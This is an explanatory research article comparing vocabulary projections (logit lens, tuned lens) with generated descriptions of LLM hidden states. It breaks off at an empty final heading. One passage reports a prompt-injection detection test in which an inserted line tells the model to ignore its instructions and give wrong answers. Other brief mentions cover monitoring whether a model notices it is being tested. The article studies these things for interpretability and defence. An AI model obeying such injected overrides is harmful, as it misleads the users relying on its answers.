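# Do generated descriptions of hidden states tell us more than the logit lens and tuned lens?

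## The two kinds of readout, and what would count as added information

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. To make the prediction, the network computes many long lists of numbers, called hidden states or activations. These numbers contain whatever the model has computed about the text at a given point, but nobody can read them directly. Interpretability researchers have built two kinds of tool that turn a hidden state into words. Vocabulary projections turn it into a ranked list of single tokens, and the best known are the logit lens (2020) and the tuned lens (2023). Verbalizers are language models that take the hidden state as input and describe it in sentences.

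A generated description may tell the reader no more about the hidden state than a list of tokens does, even though it is easier to read. A language model can write something plausible about almost anything, and it can often write a good description without the hidden state, using only the text that the target model (the model under study) was processing.

### Hidden states, layers and the output matrix

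Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer begins by looking up a vector, typically some thousands of numbers long, for each token of the text. It then sends these vectors through a stack of layers, often several dozen. At every token position the vector is a running total to which each layer adds, and researchers call this total the residual stream. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, write the work of one layer as two additions (they leave out the normalisation steps):

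x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + feedforward(x_mid)

Attention brings in information from earlier positions. At the word "she", for example, it can add information about a woman named two sentences earlier. The feed-forward block works at each position separately, and researchers often describe it as a memory that detects a pattern and adds the facts that go with it. The hidden state is the running total at one position after one layer, so a 1,000-token text produces 40,000 hidden states in a 40-layer model.

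According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the vector starts out as little more than the identity of the current token, and by the end a single matrix multiplication is enough to obtain the prediction. That matrix, called the output or unembedding matrix, W_U, has one row for every token in the vocabulary. After a normalisation step fixes the final vector's scale, multiplying it by W_U gives every token a score (a logit), which is high when the vector points in the direction of that token's row. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities. In the layers between the first and last, hidden states carry much besides a guess at the next word. The same paper lists the part of speech of the current word, the length of a line in characters, particular places, and the recognition that a conversation is a test.

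### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens applies the output matrix too early, on purpose. A pseudonymous blogger, nostalgebraist, introduced it in 2020. For a hidden state h from any layer it computes

softmax(W_U norm(h))

where norm is the model's own final normalisation. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, show why this can work at all. Since every layer only adds to the stream, the final vector equals h plus everything that the later layers add, and the logit lens amounts to setting those later additions to zero. In GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, the resulting distributions move fairly steadily towards the final prediction from one layer to the next. The method's main attraction, as Goswami and Bompilwar (2024), in *Lenses*, a teaching page, explain it, is that it needs no labelled data and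 no separately trained classifier, only the model's own output head.

The logit lens is also unreliable. With GPT-Neo-2.7B, Belrose and colleagues found no interpretable predictions before layer 21 on their sample text, even with a variant that keeps the model's last layer in place. With BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top token in more than half the layers was often the input token, which the reader already knew.

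They also measured the logit lens's bias. They averaged the lens's probability for each vocabulary item over a large sample of text, did the same for the model's final layer, and computed the KL divergence between the two averages, which measures in bits how much one probability distribution differs from another. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the divergence was around 4 to 5 bits for most layers. For comparison, the divergence between the final outputs of Pythia 160M and the much larger Pythia 12B is 0.0068 bits by the same measure. A token may therefore rank near the top of a logit lens list because of the lens's bias, regardless of what the hidden state contains.

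Belrose and colleagues trace the trouble to two causes. The later additions do not average out to zero, so dropping them shifts the result. And the layers do not share one coordinate system: directions that mean one thing at layer 10 have drifted by layer 30. The tuned lens has a correction for each,

softmax(W_U norm(A h + b))

with a separate matrix A and vector b for every layer. The vector b stands in for the average of the missing additions, and A translates from the coordinates of the middle layer to those of the last. To train them, researchers freeze the model, start from an A that changes nothing, and adjust A and b until the KL divergence between the model's final prediction and the lens's prediction is as small as they can make it, averaged over ordinary text. This is cheap. Belrose and colleagues used 250 training steps of about 262,000 tokens each, and a full set of lenses took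 under an hour on one machine with eight graphics processors. The trained lenses had far less bias than the logit lens and predicted the text better across the models they tried.

The lens is trained to match the model's own final output rather than the true next token, so training does not reward it for learning things the model does not know. This protection is good but incomplete, because if hidden states of a certain kind usually lead to a certain output, A and b can in principle learn the shortcut and display that output before the model has computed it. The lens gives the best prediction that an affine map (a matrix plus a constant) can make from an intermediate state. *Tuned Lens*, the documentation of the accompanying software, leaves out the restriction to affine maps and describes this as the best prediction that one can make.

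### What a list of single tokens leaves out

Both lenses describe a hidden state by ranking tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) puts at 32,000 to 256,000 tokens depending on the model. Each entry is a single token, and names often take several. For example, a sample passage in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes arrests at the Korean court in 1519 and breaks off in the middle of a name, after "Annals of the Jos". A vocabulary projection that worked perfectly would presumably rank "eon" first, even though the model may well represent the whole Joseon dynasty at that point.

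A list of tokens also doesn't show how the things it names are related. In the same passage, a war minister has arrested some officials and pleads for other ministers to have a say in their fate. A list containing "minister", "arrest" and "king" doesn't show who arrested whom. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* acknowledges that its own Jacobian lens, a newer vocabulary projection built on the average effect of a hidden state on later output, is also limited to single tokens.

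The other limit is specific to the tuned lens, which is trained only to match the model's next-token prediction. If a hidden state encodes that the user is a nurse, and this has no bearing on whether the next token is "the" or "a", the training does nothing to raise "nurse" in the lens's ranking of tokens. This follows from the form of the loss. Belrose and colleagues did not set out to measure it, but two of their results suggest the same thing.

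One piece of evidence comes from a test on prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts a line into the prompt telling the model to ignore its instructions and give a wrong answer. The test compared two ways of detecting the attack on Pythia 12B. One used the tuned lens's probabilities for the answer options at every layer. The other used no token probabilities and measured how far a hidden state from the middle of the model was from those of normal prompts. On a task called MC TACO, the hidden-state method separated attacked from normal prompts perfectly (a score of 1.00, where 0.5 is chance), while the lens method scored 0.68 or 0.74, depending on the outlier detector used. So the hidden states held a usable sign of the attack that was mostly missing from the token probabilities. This is weak evidence, though, because the lens method used only the answer options rather than the full vocabulary,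 and because it did better than the hidden-state method on another task, ARC-Challenge, scoring 0.71 or 0.81 against 0.57.

The other result comes from erasing directions in the hidden states of Pythia 410M, one at a time. The directions with the largest effect on the tuned lens's output generally had the largest effect on the model's output too (a rank correlation of 0.89 at layer 18). But erasing directions that barely affected the lens still changed the model's output slightly, by at least 0.002 bits. The researchers erased each direction at all positions, so some of that effect may have travelled through attention to later tokens, and a lens trained on the next token probably wouldn't show it.

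### Verbalizers, and where their words come from

To use a verbalizer, a researcher typically runs the target model on some text and saves a hidden state h. The researcher then writes a prompt containing a placeholder, and software replaces the placeholder's vector with h, usually rescaled, while the verbalizer processes the prompt. The verbalizer then generates text as usual, one token at a time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use a prompt that requests four or five snippets of text about the vector. Others ask a question, such as which country a person comes from.

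Verbalizers differ mainly in how they are trained. Patchscopes uses a language model without further training. Activation oracles are language models fine-tuned to answer questions about hidden states inserted into them. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is trained together with a second model that has to rebuild the hidden state from the description alone.

In all of them, a language model writes the description, and it can draw on everything it learned in its own training as well as on the hidden state. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, illustrate the problem this creates with a person called Alice. The target model has processed a text that mentions her, and the researcher asks the verbalizer for her country of origin. The target model may have learned the country and encoded it in the hidden state, from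 which the verbalizer reads it. Or the hidden state may carry little more than her name, and the verbalizer may supply the country from its own training. The answer is the same in both cases, but only in the first does it give the researcher information about the target model that was not already in the input text. Li and colleagues call this privileged information.

Finding the cause of a wrong answer is just as difficult. Goswami and Bompilwar say that with Patchscopes, the error could come from the model under study, the interpreting model, or the wording of the prompt.

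A language model can add much more of its own content to a readout than a matrix can. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry most that the verbalizer could draw its own inferences and describe structure that the hidden state does not contain. This is usually called confabulation, which here means making a fluent statement that the hidden state does not support.

The definition is hard to apply because nobody has an independent record of what a hidden state supports. In practice, researchers check claims about the input text instead, and this substitute errs in both directions. If a text mentions a dynasty and the description says the text names a particular king, the claim is false of the text, but the target model may have represented that king. Conversely, a verbalizer can correctly guess the subject of a text when the state gave it no grounds to. For this reason, *How robust are natural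 language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, calls a description of dogs for a baking recipe "implausible" rather than "false".

### What "adds information" can mean

There is a sense in which no readout adds anything. Let Q be any fact about the target model's state that one wants to know, and R a readout computed from h. The data processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, says that

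I(Q; R) ≤ I(Q; h)

where I is mutual information, the average amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Processing can lose information about Q and cannot create it. The theorem covers verbalizers as well as lenses, provided that h is the only thing about this particular case that goes in. A leading question breaks the condition. If the researcher asks whether the model thinks the user is Russian, the idea of a Russian user came from the researcher, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give more weight to unprompted descriptions for this reason.

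The lenses lose little information by this standard. A vocabulary has many more entries than a hidden state has numbers, so the complete set of scores generally determines the vector that went into W_U, and *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* lists both lenses among the methods from which one can reconstruct the hidden state. Information is lost when a person looks at only the top ten tokens and ignores the other hundred thousand. The hidden state is in turn computed from the input text, so someone with the text, the model's weights and unlimited time could derive everything in it.

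We should therefore judge a readout by what it makes usable to a reader with ordinary means. The word "Oslo" contains less information than the coordinates 59.9 north, 10.7 east, but most people learn more from it, because someone with an atlas has already looked up the place. A verbalizer can legitimately use its own knowledge in the same way. But if it writes "Oslo, on a cold morning, with the trams running late", the cold and the late trams did not come from the coordinates.

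Three comparisons help to tell these cases apart, and they answer different questions.

Comparing the description with the token list from the same hidden state shows whether the reader learns more from sentences than from single tokens, but it doesn't show where the extra content came from. The comparison also favours longer texts. An NLA description runs to around 500 tokens, so it has more chances to contain the right word than a list of ten tokens.

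A text-only baseline is a model that receives the input text and the question but no hidden state from the target model. Li and colleagues reason that if this baseline does as well as the verbalizer, the test did not require privileged information, so a high score is no evidence that the verbalizer provided any. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that this applies to their own tests, since a language model with the full input would probably score high on all of them.

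A verbalizer that only matches the baseline may still have used the hidden state, and there is an argument for caring about its description even then. Someone monitoring a model may want to know whether the model had noticed, at a given moment, that it was being tested. A second model that reads the whole transcript can combine clues that the target never combined. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that a verbalizer given a single hidden state is less able to do this. If they are right, its answer is better evidence about the target even when it is no more accurate. This argument is reasonable, but it needs separate evidence, because accuracy on questions about the text cannot support it.

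The remaining comparison gives the verbalizer a wrong hidden state, such as one from a different text at the same layer, and scores the description against the original text. Anything the description still gets right comes from guessing what texts are usually about. Lenses need this control too. Belrose and colleagues projected weight matrices of Pythia 125M onto the vocabulary and scored how coherent the top tokens were. On one type of matrix, the tuned lens scored 0.124 and the logit lens 0.075. On randomly shuffled matrices, they still scored 0.116 and 0.070, so the tuned lens beat its own control by 0.008 and the logit lens by 0.005. Most of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens therefore came from the lens itself rather than from the matrices.

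The comparisons can give very different results. Suppose a researcher has 100 hidden states, each from a text about a person, and wants to know the person's occupation. The occupation is among the lens's top tokens in 20 cases, and the verbalizer outputs it in 60. A text-only baseline outputs it in 55. When the researcher shuffles the hidden states among the texts, the verbalizer still outputs it in 30.

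The verbalizer gets 40 more cases right than the lens, and a paper could truthfully report that descriptions recover three times as much as token lists. Shuffling the hidden states lowers the verbalizer's score from 60 to 30, so about half of its success depends on having the right hidden state. But the right hidden state may help only because it carries information about the input text, and the baseline measures how many cases can be solved from the text alone. If the verbalizer also gets all 55 of the baseline's correct cases right, then only 5 of its 60 required information from the hidden state that was not in the text.

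The figure could also be higher. With these totals, both methods could be right in as few as 15 of the same cases. The verbalizer would then be right in 45 cases where the baseline was wrong, and the baseline right in 40 where the verbalizer was wrong. Telling these situations apart requires case-by-case results. Li and colleagues compare such results with McNemar's test, which uses only the cases where one method succeeds and the other fails. In the invented example, if the methods disagree in only 5 cases, all favouring the verbalizer, chance alone would produce a split that lopsided about 6 times in 100. With 100 hidden states, the researcher therefore could not rule out that the verbalizer had added nothing to the text.

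## Patchscopes against the logit lens and tuned lens

The claim that generated text tells us more about a hidden state than a list of tokens comes mainly from *Patchscopes* (Gandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024). *Patchscopes* argues that vocabulary projections work poorly in early layers and give only likely tokens where a reader would want an explanation. It proposes having a language model write the explanation, with no extra training. Only one of the paper's experiments compares this method with the logit lens and the tuned lens, and in that experiment the method also outputs a single token.

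### The procedure, and the lenses as special cases

The method needs two prompts. The target model processes the source prompt, and the researcher writes the second prompt to draw out a particular kind of information. The original paper calls this second prompt the target prompt. *Can Large Language Models Explain Their Internal Mechanisms?* (Hussein, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2024), an interactive introduction to the method, calls it the inspection prompt, a name that is harder to confuse with the target model.

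Caciularu and Ghandeharioun (2024), in *Patchscopes*, Google's own summary of the work, give an example in which the source prompt begins "Patchscopes is robust. It helps interpret" and the researcher wants to know what the model takes "It" to mean. The steps are:

1. Run the target model on the source prompt and save the hidden state h at a chosen position and layer. Here that is the state at "It" after layer 4.
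2. If necessary, apply a mapping f to h. This matters mostly when the verbalizer is a different model from the target. Otherwise f usually changes nothing.
3. Run the verbalizer on the inspection prompt up to a chosen layer, and at a chosen position overwrite its own hidden state with f(h). In the example, the inspection prompt is "cat->cat; 135->135; hello->hello; ?" and the researcher overwrites the state at the question mark.
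4. Let the verbalizer run through its remaining layers and generate text. It continues the pattern by repeating whatever now stands at the question mark, and the output is "Patchscopes".

So by layer 4, the state at "It" already carried the name from the previous sentence.

After step 3, nothing more from the source prompt can reach the verbalizer, so its output must come from the vector, the inspection prompt or its own weights. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that the layers after the insertion can add information. A correct answer therefore shows that further computation can get the answer from the state, but not that the state stored it.

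The logit lens and tuned lens are both special cases of Patchscopes. If the researcher inserts the state at the verbalizer's last layer, only the final normalisation and the output matrix remain. The result is the logit lens if f leaves the state unchanged, and the tuned lens if f is a learned affine map. In both cases, the wording of the inspection prompt makes no difference, because no attention layer is left to combine it with the state.

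Patchscopes and the two lenses differ in how many of a language model's layers process the vector. If Patchscopes inserts a state from layer 15 of a 40-layer model back at layer 15, the state passes through 25 more layers, compared with none under either lens. Those 25 layers can decode much more complicated encodings than a matrix can, but they also contain most of the model's knowledge about the world.

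### Predicting the next token from a middle layer

Ghandeharioun and colleagues compared Patchscopes with the two lenses by how early in the model each method could read off the final prediction. They tested LLaMA2 13B, Vicuna 13B, Pythia 12B and GPT-J 6B. They took 12,000 samples from the Pile, a large public collection of text, and cut each one off at a random point. They used 10,000 to fit the tuned lens and 2,000 to test all the methods. For Patchscopes, they used an inspection prompt in the "cat->cat" pattern, with one to ten randomly chosen tokens, and put each hidden state back in at the layer it came from.

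They scored the methods in two ways. Precision@1 is the share of cases in which a method's top token is also the top token of the model's final output. Surprisal is

−log p(t)

where t is the method's top token and p(t) is the probability that the model's final output gives it. Surprisal treats a near miss more kindly. If the model ends up with 50% on "York" and 40% on "Jersey", a method that names "Jersey" fails on precision, but its surprisal is only 0.92, against 0.69 for "York".

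From layer 10 upwards, Patchscopes beat both lenses in all four models, with gains of up to 98% in layers 18 to 22. Below layer 10, all three methods did badly. Patchscopes was level with the logit lens, and the tuned lens was slightly better than either. Caciularu and Ghandeharioun report the result for the later layers in the summary but do not mention these first ten, which make up a quarter of a 40-layer model and more than a third of the 28 layers in GPT-J.

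Ghandeharioun and colleagues expected low scores in the early layers, since the model is still combining the words of the input there. The scoring may also lower the results, because this test counts any answer except the next word as wrong. A repetition prompt should produce the current word, or what it refers to, as it did with "It" at layer 4. The low early scores therefore don't mean that the early states contain nothing readable.

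The tuned lens in this test was also trained differently from the original. Belrose and colleagues trained theirs to match the model's output probabilities, on about 65 million tokens. Ghandeharioun and colleagues instead fitted a least-squares regression that brings the mapped vector close to the final one, using one pair of vectors from each of the 10,000 samples. Least squares penalises errors equally in every direction, even directions that barely affect the prediction. The regression will also overfit with only 10,000 examples, because a GPT-J hidden state has 4,096 numbers and the regression has to estimate 4,097 coefficients for each number it predicts. A tuned lens trained in the original way would probably have scored higher, though it is hard to say by how much.

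Apart from that, the comparison is fair. Each method predicts one token from the same hidden state, and the prediction is scored against the model's own output. The random tokens in the prompt give no hint about the text, and five different sets of them gave similar results in LLaMA2. I think this is good evidence that a model's own later layers decode a middle state better than a matrix does.

 

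The output is still a ranking of single tokens, though. The experiment shows that Patchscopes can serve as a better vocabulary projection, but it doesn't test whether readers learn more from a sentence than from a list. It also doesn't show that the prediction was already fixed by layer 18, since the later layers may have finished computing it during the readout.

A more recent comparison raises the same doubt. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), which studies whether models' written reasoning reflects their internal states, compares the logit lens with Patchscopes on 8,864 reasoning steps from three models, recording whether each readout matched the correct answer. In the middle layers, the two methods agreed on 75.6% of steps, and only Patchscopes found the answer in the other 24.4%. At the final layers, they agreed on 74.7%, and only the logit lens found the answer in 1.5%,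 which leaves about 24% where only Patchscopes did.

The final-layer result is odd because the logit lens at that layer gives the model's own output, so in almost a quarter of steps Patchscopes found a correct answer that the model was not about to write. The state may have held the answer for later use, or the extra layers may have computed it during the readout, but we can't tell which from agreement rates.

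### How much one hidden state holds

A description can tell us more than a token list only if the hidden state holds something that a single token can't express, and there is good evidence that it often does.

Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Future Lens*, tested whether one state predicts tokens further ahead than the next one. After "Madison Square Garden is located in", for example, GPT-J continues with "New York City". They saved the state at "in", inserted it into an unrelated prompt, added "New", and checked whether the model went on to "York". They did this for 1,000 positions at which GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly. Some of the prompts were ordinary phrases, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about". Others consisted of ten vectors that they had trained for the purpose. They also tried linear maps, which work like a tuned lens for later tokens. The best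 accuracy of each was:

| Readout | Second token ahead | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained prompt | 48.4% | 43.7% | 46.9% |
| Ordinary prompt | 20.8% | 30.0% | 36.5% |
| Linear map to the final state | 29.2% | 19.0% | 15.8% |

The columns for the third and fourth tokens make the prompts look better than they are. When the model has to produce "City", the prompt already contains "New York", so the continuation is easy to guess. This probably explains why ordinary prompts do better at longer distances, while the linear maps, which get only the hidden state, do worse.

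The second token gives the clearest result, because Pal and colleagues report a baseline for it that uses no hidden state. Guessing from the preceding token alone, using word-pair frequencies in the Pile, scores 20.1%. The trained prompt more than doubles that, so the state does carry information about the token after next. The trained prompt worked best on states from the middle layers, whereas the immediate next token is easiest to read at the last layer. An ordinary prompt, which is what Patchscopes uses, scored only 20.8%, so without training the prompt mostly failed to bring out this information. Pal and colleagues tested only GPT-J, so other models may differ.

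Another test uses words that the tokenizer splits into pieces. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, took such words from Wikipedia text, saved Llama2-7B's hidden state at the last piece, and inserted it at the X in the prompt "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)". For "unhappiness", which the tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness", the model has to write all three pieces from the state at "appiness". It wrote the whole word for 64% of words with states from layers 5 to 7, and for 77.4% with a state from at least one layer.

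The success rate rose sharply around layers 3 and 4, which suggests that the verbalizer was not only guessing these words from their endings, though it could guess some that way. Guessing should work just as well on states from the first layers, since they already contain the last piece. Kaplan and colleagues also found that the last piece attends strongly to the earlier pieces in the first two or three layers and much less afterwards, which fits the idea that the model assembles the word in those early layers.

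Longer names are harder to interpret. In *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025) trained one vector per layer to make a model write out a name from the hidden state at the name's last token. The best models reproduced up to 65% of names exactly, compared with 9% of random three-token strings. Morand and colleagues conclude that models have special mechanisms for representing names.

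That may be right, but a model can also complete a familiar name from a fragment, which it can't do with a random string. Morand and colleagues found that a name's frequency in the training data mattered more than its length, which fits both explanations. Even when the model could see the original text and only had to copy it, it copied 93% of names correctly but at most 19% of random strings. So part of the gap between 65% and 9% probably comes from the task being harder for random strings rather than from what the hidden state holds.

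### A name, layer by layer

Gandeharioun and colleagues' best-known examples show a model working out who a name refers to. The inspection prompt lists three subjects with short descriptions, such as "Syria: Country in the Middle East", and ends with the placeholder "x". The researchers insert the hidden state from the last token of a name at "x", and the verbalizer continues with a description. For "Diana, Princess of Wales", the descriptions from Vicuna 13B amounted to this:

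| Layer | Generated description | What it fits |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | A country within the UK | Wales |
| 3 | A European country | Wales |
| 4 | A title for queens who reign or who are married to a king | Princess of Wales, as a title |
| 5 | A title for the woman married to the Prince of Wales | Princess of Wales, as a title |
| 6 | Her name and dates, her marriage to Prince Charles, her beauty and humanitarian work | Diana |

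The hidden state comes from the token "Wales" at every layer. In the first layers it encodes little more than that word. Attention then adds information from the earlier words, starting with the nearest.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues did not run the logit lens on these states. They say that vocabulary projections show no clear pattern in early layers. Belrose and colleagues found that, for some models, the top token in those layers is often the input token. No vocabulary has an entry for "Diana, Princess of Wales", so a lens could at best rank related tokens. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) gives a similar case, in which the Jacobian lens ranked "black" eighth for a state that should represent a black hole, although "black" would fit black coffee equally well.

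A projection does better when the whole word has its own vocabulary entry. Kaplan and colleagues split ordinary single-token words at random into two to five pieces ("cats" might become "ca" and "ts"). They then compared the hidden state at the last piece with the model's input embeddings, rather than its output matrix, because they wanted the current word and not the next one. At layer 15, the closest embedding was that of the original word in more than 80% of cases.

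In later layers, a lens can also show facts about the subject. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) measured what share of the top 50 tokens at a subject's last position were words closely related to the subject, and found that it rose through the layers to nearly 50%. For Diana, these tokens might include "Charles" and "royal", which would give the reader a good idea of who the subject was but wouldn't show that she married Charles.

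The descriptions state that relation in a sentence, but as with Alice's country of origin, a layer-6 state that contained only Diana's identity could produce the same text.

The verbalizer's own tendencies are even clearer in the early layers. For "Alexander the Great", Pythia 12B decoded the layer-1 state as "Great Britain", and at layer 2 it wrote about the Wall Street Crash of 1929, which the researchers interpret as the Great Depression. For the last token of "Titanic", "c", Pythia wrote "cloud" and described Apple's storage service. For "Will Smith", Vicuna began with the Smithsonian museum and Pythia with the gun maker Smith & Wesson.

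Gandeharioun and colleagues describe these as different entities that the model reflects before it reaches the right one. A simpler explanation is that the state holds little more than "Great", "c" or "Smith" at that point, and the verbalizer completes it with a common phrase. According to Gong and colleagues, a later paper, *Faithful-Patchscopes*, found that familiar word associations can override what the inserted state carries. In Gong and colleagues' own tests, models given the source text and the correct first token of a concept completed it correctly in 89.9% of cases. Language models complete phrases easily, so a complete phrase in the output is weak evidence that the state contained the whole phrase.

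Ghandeharioun and colleagues generated descriptions of the 200 most popular and 200 least popular subjects in a question-answering dataset, using hidden states from the first ten layers. They scored each description by how much its wording overlapped with Wikipedia's description of the subject. Scores rose over the first five layers and then slowly fell, and the least popular subjects scored much lower than the most popular ones.

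The fall seems to come from the method rather than the hidden states. When the researcher inserts a state at layer 7, the verbalizer has already processed the placeholder "x" through the layers below, and later tokens can still attend to what those layers computed. For "Paris Hilton", Vicuna correctly described a socialite at layers 5 and 6, but from layer 7 on it described a placeholder for a variable. Hussein and colleagues avoided this by always inserting at the first layer. With that change, they found that a 40-layer model typically resolves names within its first 20 layers.

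In another experiment, Ghandeharioun and colleagues gave hidden states from Vicuna 7B to the larger Vicuna 13B. The resulting descriptions were generally closer to Wikipedia's than the 7B model's descriptions of its own states. Because the states were the same, the improvement came from the larger verbalizer, which may have read them better or may simply have known more about the subjects.

### SelfIE and the Mount Everest problem

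*SelfIE* (Chen, Vondrick and Mao, 2024) introduced a very similar method at about the same time. Its prompt contains a message made up of five placeholders and a reply that begins "Sure, I'll summarize your message:". The method replaces all five placeholders with the same hidden state, always at layer 3, whichever layer the state came from. The model, usually LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, then completes the summary. Patchscopes is a general scheme with many possible prompts and layers, while SelfIE is mostly this one open-ended set-up.

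Chen and colleagues also tried to separate what the state contributes from what the model adds. If the summary says that Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction, the state may contain the whole statement, or only the mountain. They therefore give each generated token t_i a relevancy score,

P(t_i | prompt, earlier tokens, h) − P(t_i | prompt, earlier tokens)

which is the token's probability with the hidden state inserted minus its probability without it. If "tourist" is just as likely after "Mount Everest is a popular" when the state is missing, its score is near zero, and the word probably came from the model's habit of continuing text.

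Patchscopes lacks this useful check, but the check can mislead in both directions. Even if the state encoded tourism, the word "tourism" would score low, because the earlier words already make it likely. And a high score shows only that the vector caused the word. If the prompt asks for a country's capital and the vector contains only "France", "Paris" will score high even though the model supplied the city.

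SelfIE's main accuracy test used synthetic game worlds where an object was in one of two states, and the prompt asked the model to choose between them. Accuracy was 60% to 80% depending on the layer, about as good as a linear classifier trained on 100 examples. Guessing would give about 50%, so the method works, but its descriptions are far from reliable.

### Asking for a particular attribute

Gandeharioun and colleagues also used Patchscopes to ask for specific facts. To find a country's largest city, they inserted the state from the last token of the country's name into a prompt like "The largest city in x" and checked whether the city appeared in the next 20 tokens. They compared this with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the attribute from the hidden state. The model was GPT-J, and the data were 1,453 examples from 12 tasks. Averaged over all source layers, the accuracies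 were:

| Task | Probe | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit: inside colour | 37.4% | 38.0% |
| Fruit: outside colour | 35.5% | 71.0% |
| Object: broader category | 65.6% | 54.8% |
| Substance: solid, liquid or gas | 73.8% | 91.9% |
| Tool: task | 10.1% | 48.1% |
| Company: chief executive | 5.0% | 47.8% |
| Country: currency | 17.7% | 51.0% |
| Food: country | 5.1% | 63.8% |
| Athlete: position | 75.9% | 72.2% |
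| Athlete: sport | 53.8% | 46.3% |
| Product: company | 58.9% | 63.2% |
| Star: constellation | 17.5% | 18.4% |

Patchscopes was significantly better than the probe on six tasks, and the probe was significantly better on one, the category of an object. Patchscopes' advantage was mainly in the early layers, and nearly all its losses were in later ones. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggest that by then the state has shifted towards predicting the next token, which makes the attribute harder to extract. Hussein and colleagues show the same pattern for eight tasks. Patchscopes won in the early layers on seven of them, and the probe won in some later layers on four.

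Caciularu and Ghandeharioun write that Patchscopes "significantly outperforms other techniques" here, but the test compared it only with the probe. The probe had very little training data. The currency task had 83 source prompts for 14 currencies, with up to five prompts sampled for each country, so many currencies were probably represented by only one or two countries. A probe can't name a currency that is missing from its training examples. Its low score is therefore weak evidence about how much the hidden state contains, and no evidence about what a lens would have shown.

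The scoring also favours Patchscopes. For each source layer, the researchers tried every insertion layer and counted a success if the answer appeared in any of the resulting texts. GPT-J has 28 layers, so Patchscopes had 28 attempts of up to 20 tokens each, while the probe had one guess. If each attempt had an independent 3% chance of containing the answer, at least one of the 28 would succeed 57% of the time (1 − 0.97^28). The true inflation of the success rate is smaller because neighbouring layers tend to give similar texts, so the attempts are not independent. A researcher who doesn't already know the answer also can't tell which of the 28 texts to believe.

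The same problem is worse in the paper's results on two-step questions, such as who is the chief executive of the company that created Visual Basic. Patchscopes raised Vicuna 13B's accuracy on 46 of these questions from 19.57% to 50% by moving a hidden state from one part of the question to another. A question counted as solved if any pair of source and insertion layers worked, and a 40-layer model has 1,600 pairs. The researchers present this as a proof of concept rather than a practical method.

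Even with a single insertion layer, a correct attribute would be hard to interpret. The prompt already names the relation, and the researchers kept only facts that GPT-J could state when asked in ordinary text. A hidden state that held just the word "Spain" would therefore be enough to produce the answer "Madrid". The experiment had no text-only baseline, but Li and colleagues later added one.

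## Attribute questions answered without any hidden state

Li and colleagues reran six of the attribute tests that earlier papers had used as evidence for verbalizers, and added a text-only baseline. On average, this baseline did at least as well as the better of the two verbalizers they tested. They also ran two experiments to investigate where the verbalizers' answers come from. In one, they rebuilt the input text from the hidden states, and in the other, they gave the target model and the verbalizer different knowledge.

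### A verbalizer trained on questions and answers

The two verbalizers were Patchscopes and one from *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2026). The paper is named after the task of answering open-ended questions about hidden states, and its method of training a verbalizer for that task is Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT). Patchscopes inserts a middle-layer state into a model that wasn't trained on such input, and Pan and colleagues attribute Patchscopes' brittleness to this mismatch. LIT addresses it by training the model on such input. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, agrees that fine-tuning addresses the mismatch, but lists generalisation among LIT's weaknesses.

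For each training example, the target model gets an instruction followed by an ordinary question, such as "Be a pirate. What color is the sky?", and replies in character. OpenAI's o1-preview then writes questions and answers about the instruction. One answer is that the model's goal is to sail the seven seas. The software saves the target's hidden states at layer 15 and inserts them at the bottom of a copy of the target. Fine-tuning then adjusts the copy until it gives the written answer. The 16,732 examples cover goals, personas and facts stated in the context.

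LIT also receives much more than Patchscopes. In Li and colleagues' tests, Patchscopes got only the state of the last input token, while LIT got the states of all the tokens at a layer. For the input "the reverse of the New Zealand fifty-cent coin,", LIT has the states at "New" and "Zealand", while Patchscopes has only what attention has carried to the comma. Pan and colleagues saw a risk that a verbalizer given the states at "Be a pirate" could learn to read the word "pirate" off them, so in some training examples they withheld those states and supplied only the ones at the question about the sky.

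On attribute questions, Pan and colleagues found that LIT beat earlier verbalizers by 38.2 percentage points and linear probes by 32.2, but all of these methods read hidden states. They compared LIT with GPT-4, which read only text, in a different test, where a hidden system prompt told the target model to pretend to be a famous person. LIT received the hidden states from the user's messages, and GPT-4 read the whole dialogue except the system prompt. LIT identified the person more often, by 18.7 points on a list of 25 scientists and by 2.7 on an easier list. In one example, the dialogue hinted at a codebreaker, and GPT-4 couldn't tell Claude Shannon from Alan Turing.

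LIT must have extracted real information about the persona from the hidden states at the user's words, because attention had carried it there. But the persona's name was in a part of the target model's input that GPT-4 didn't get. A model with the complete input could have read the name. The test shows that LIT can recover text from elsewhere in the prompt, which is useful when that text is missing, but the recovered text isn't privileged information in Li and colleagues' sense.

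### Six relations, with and without hidden states

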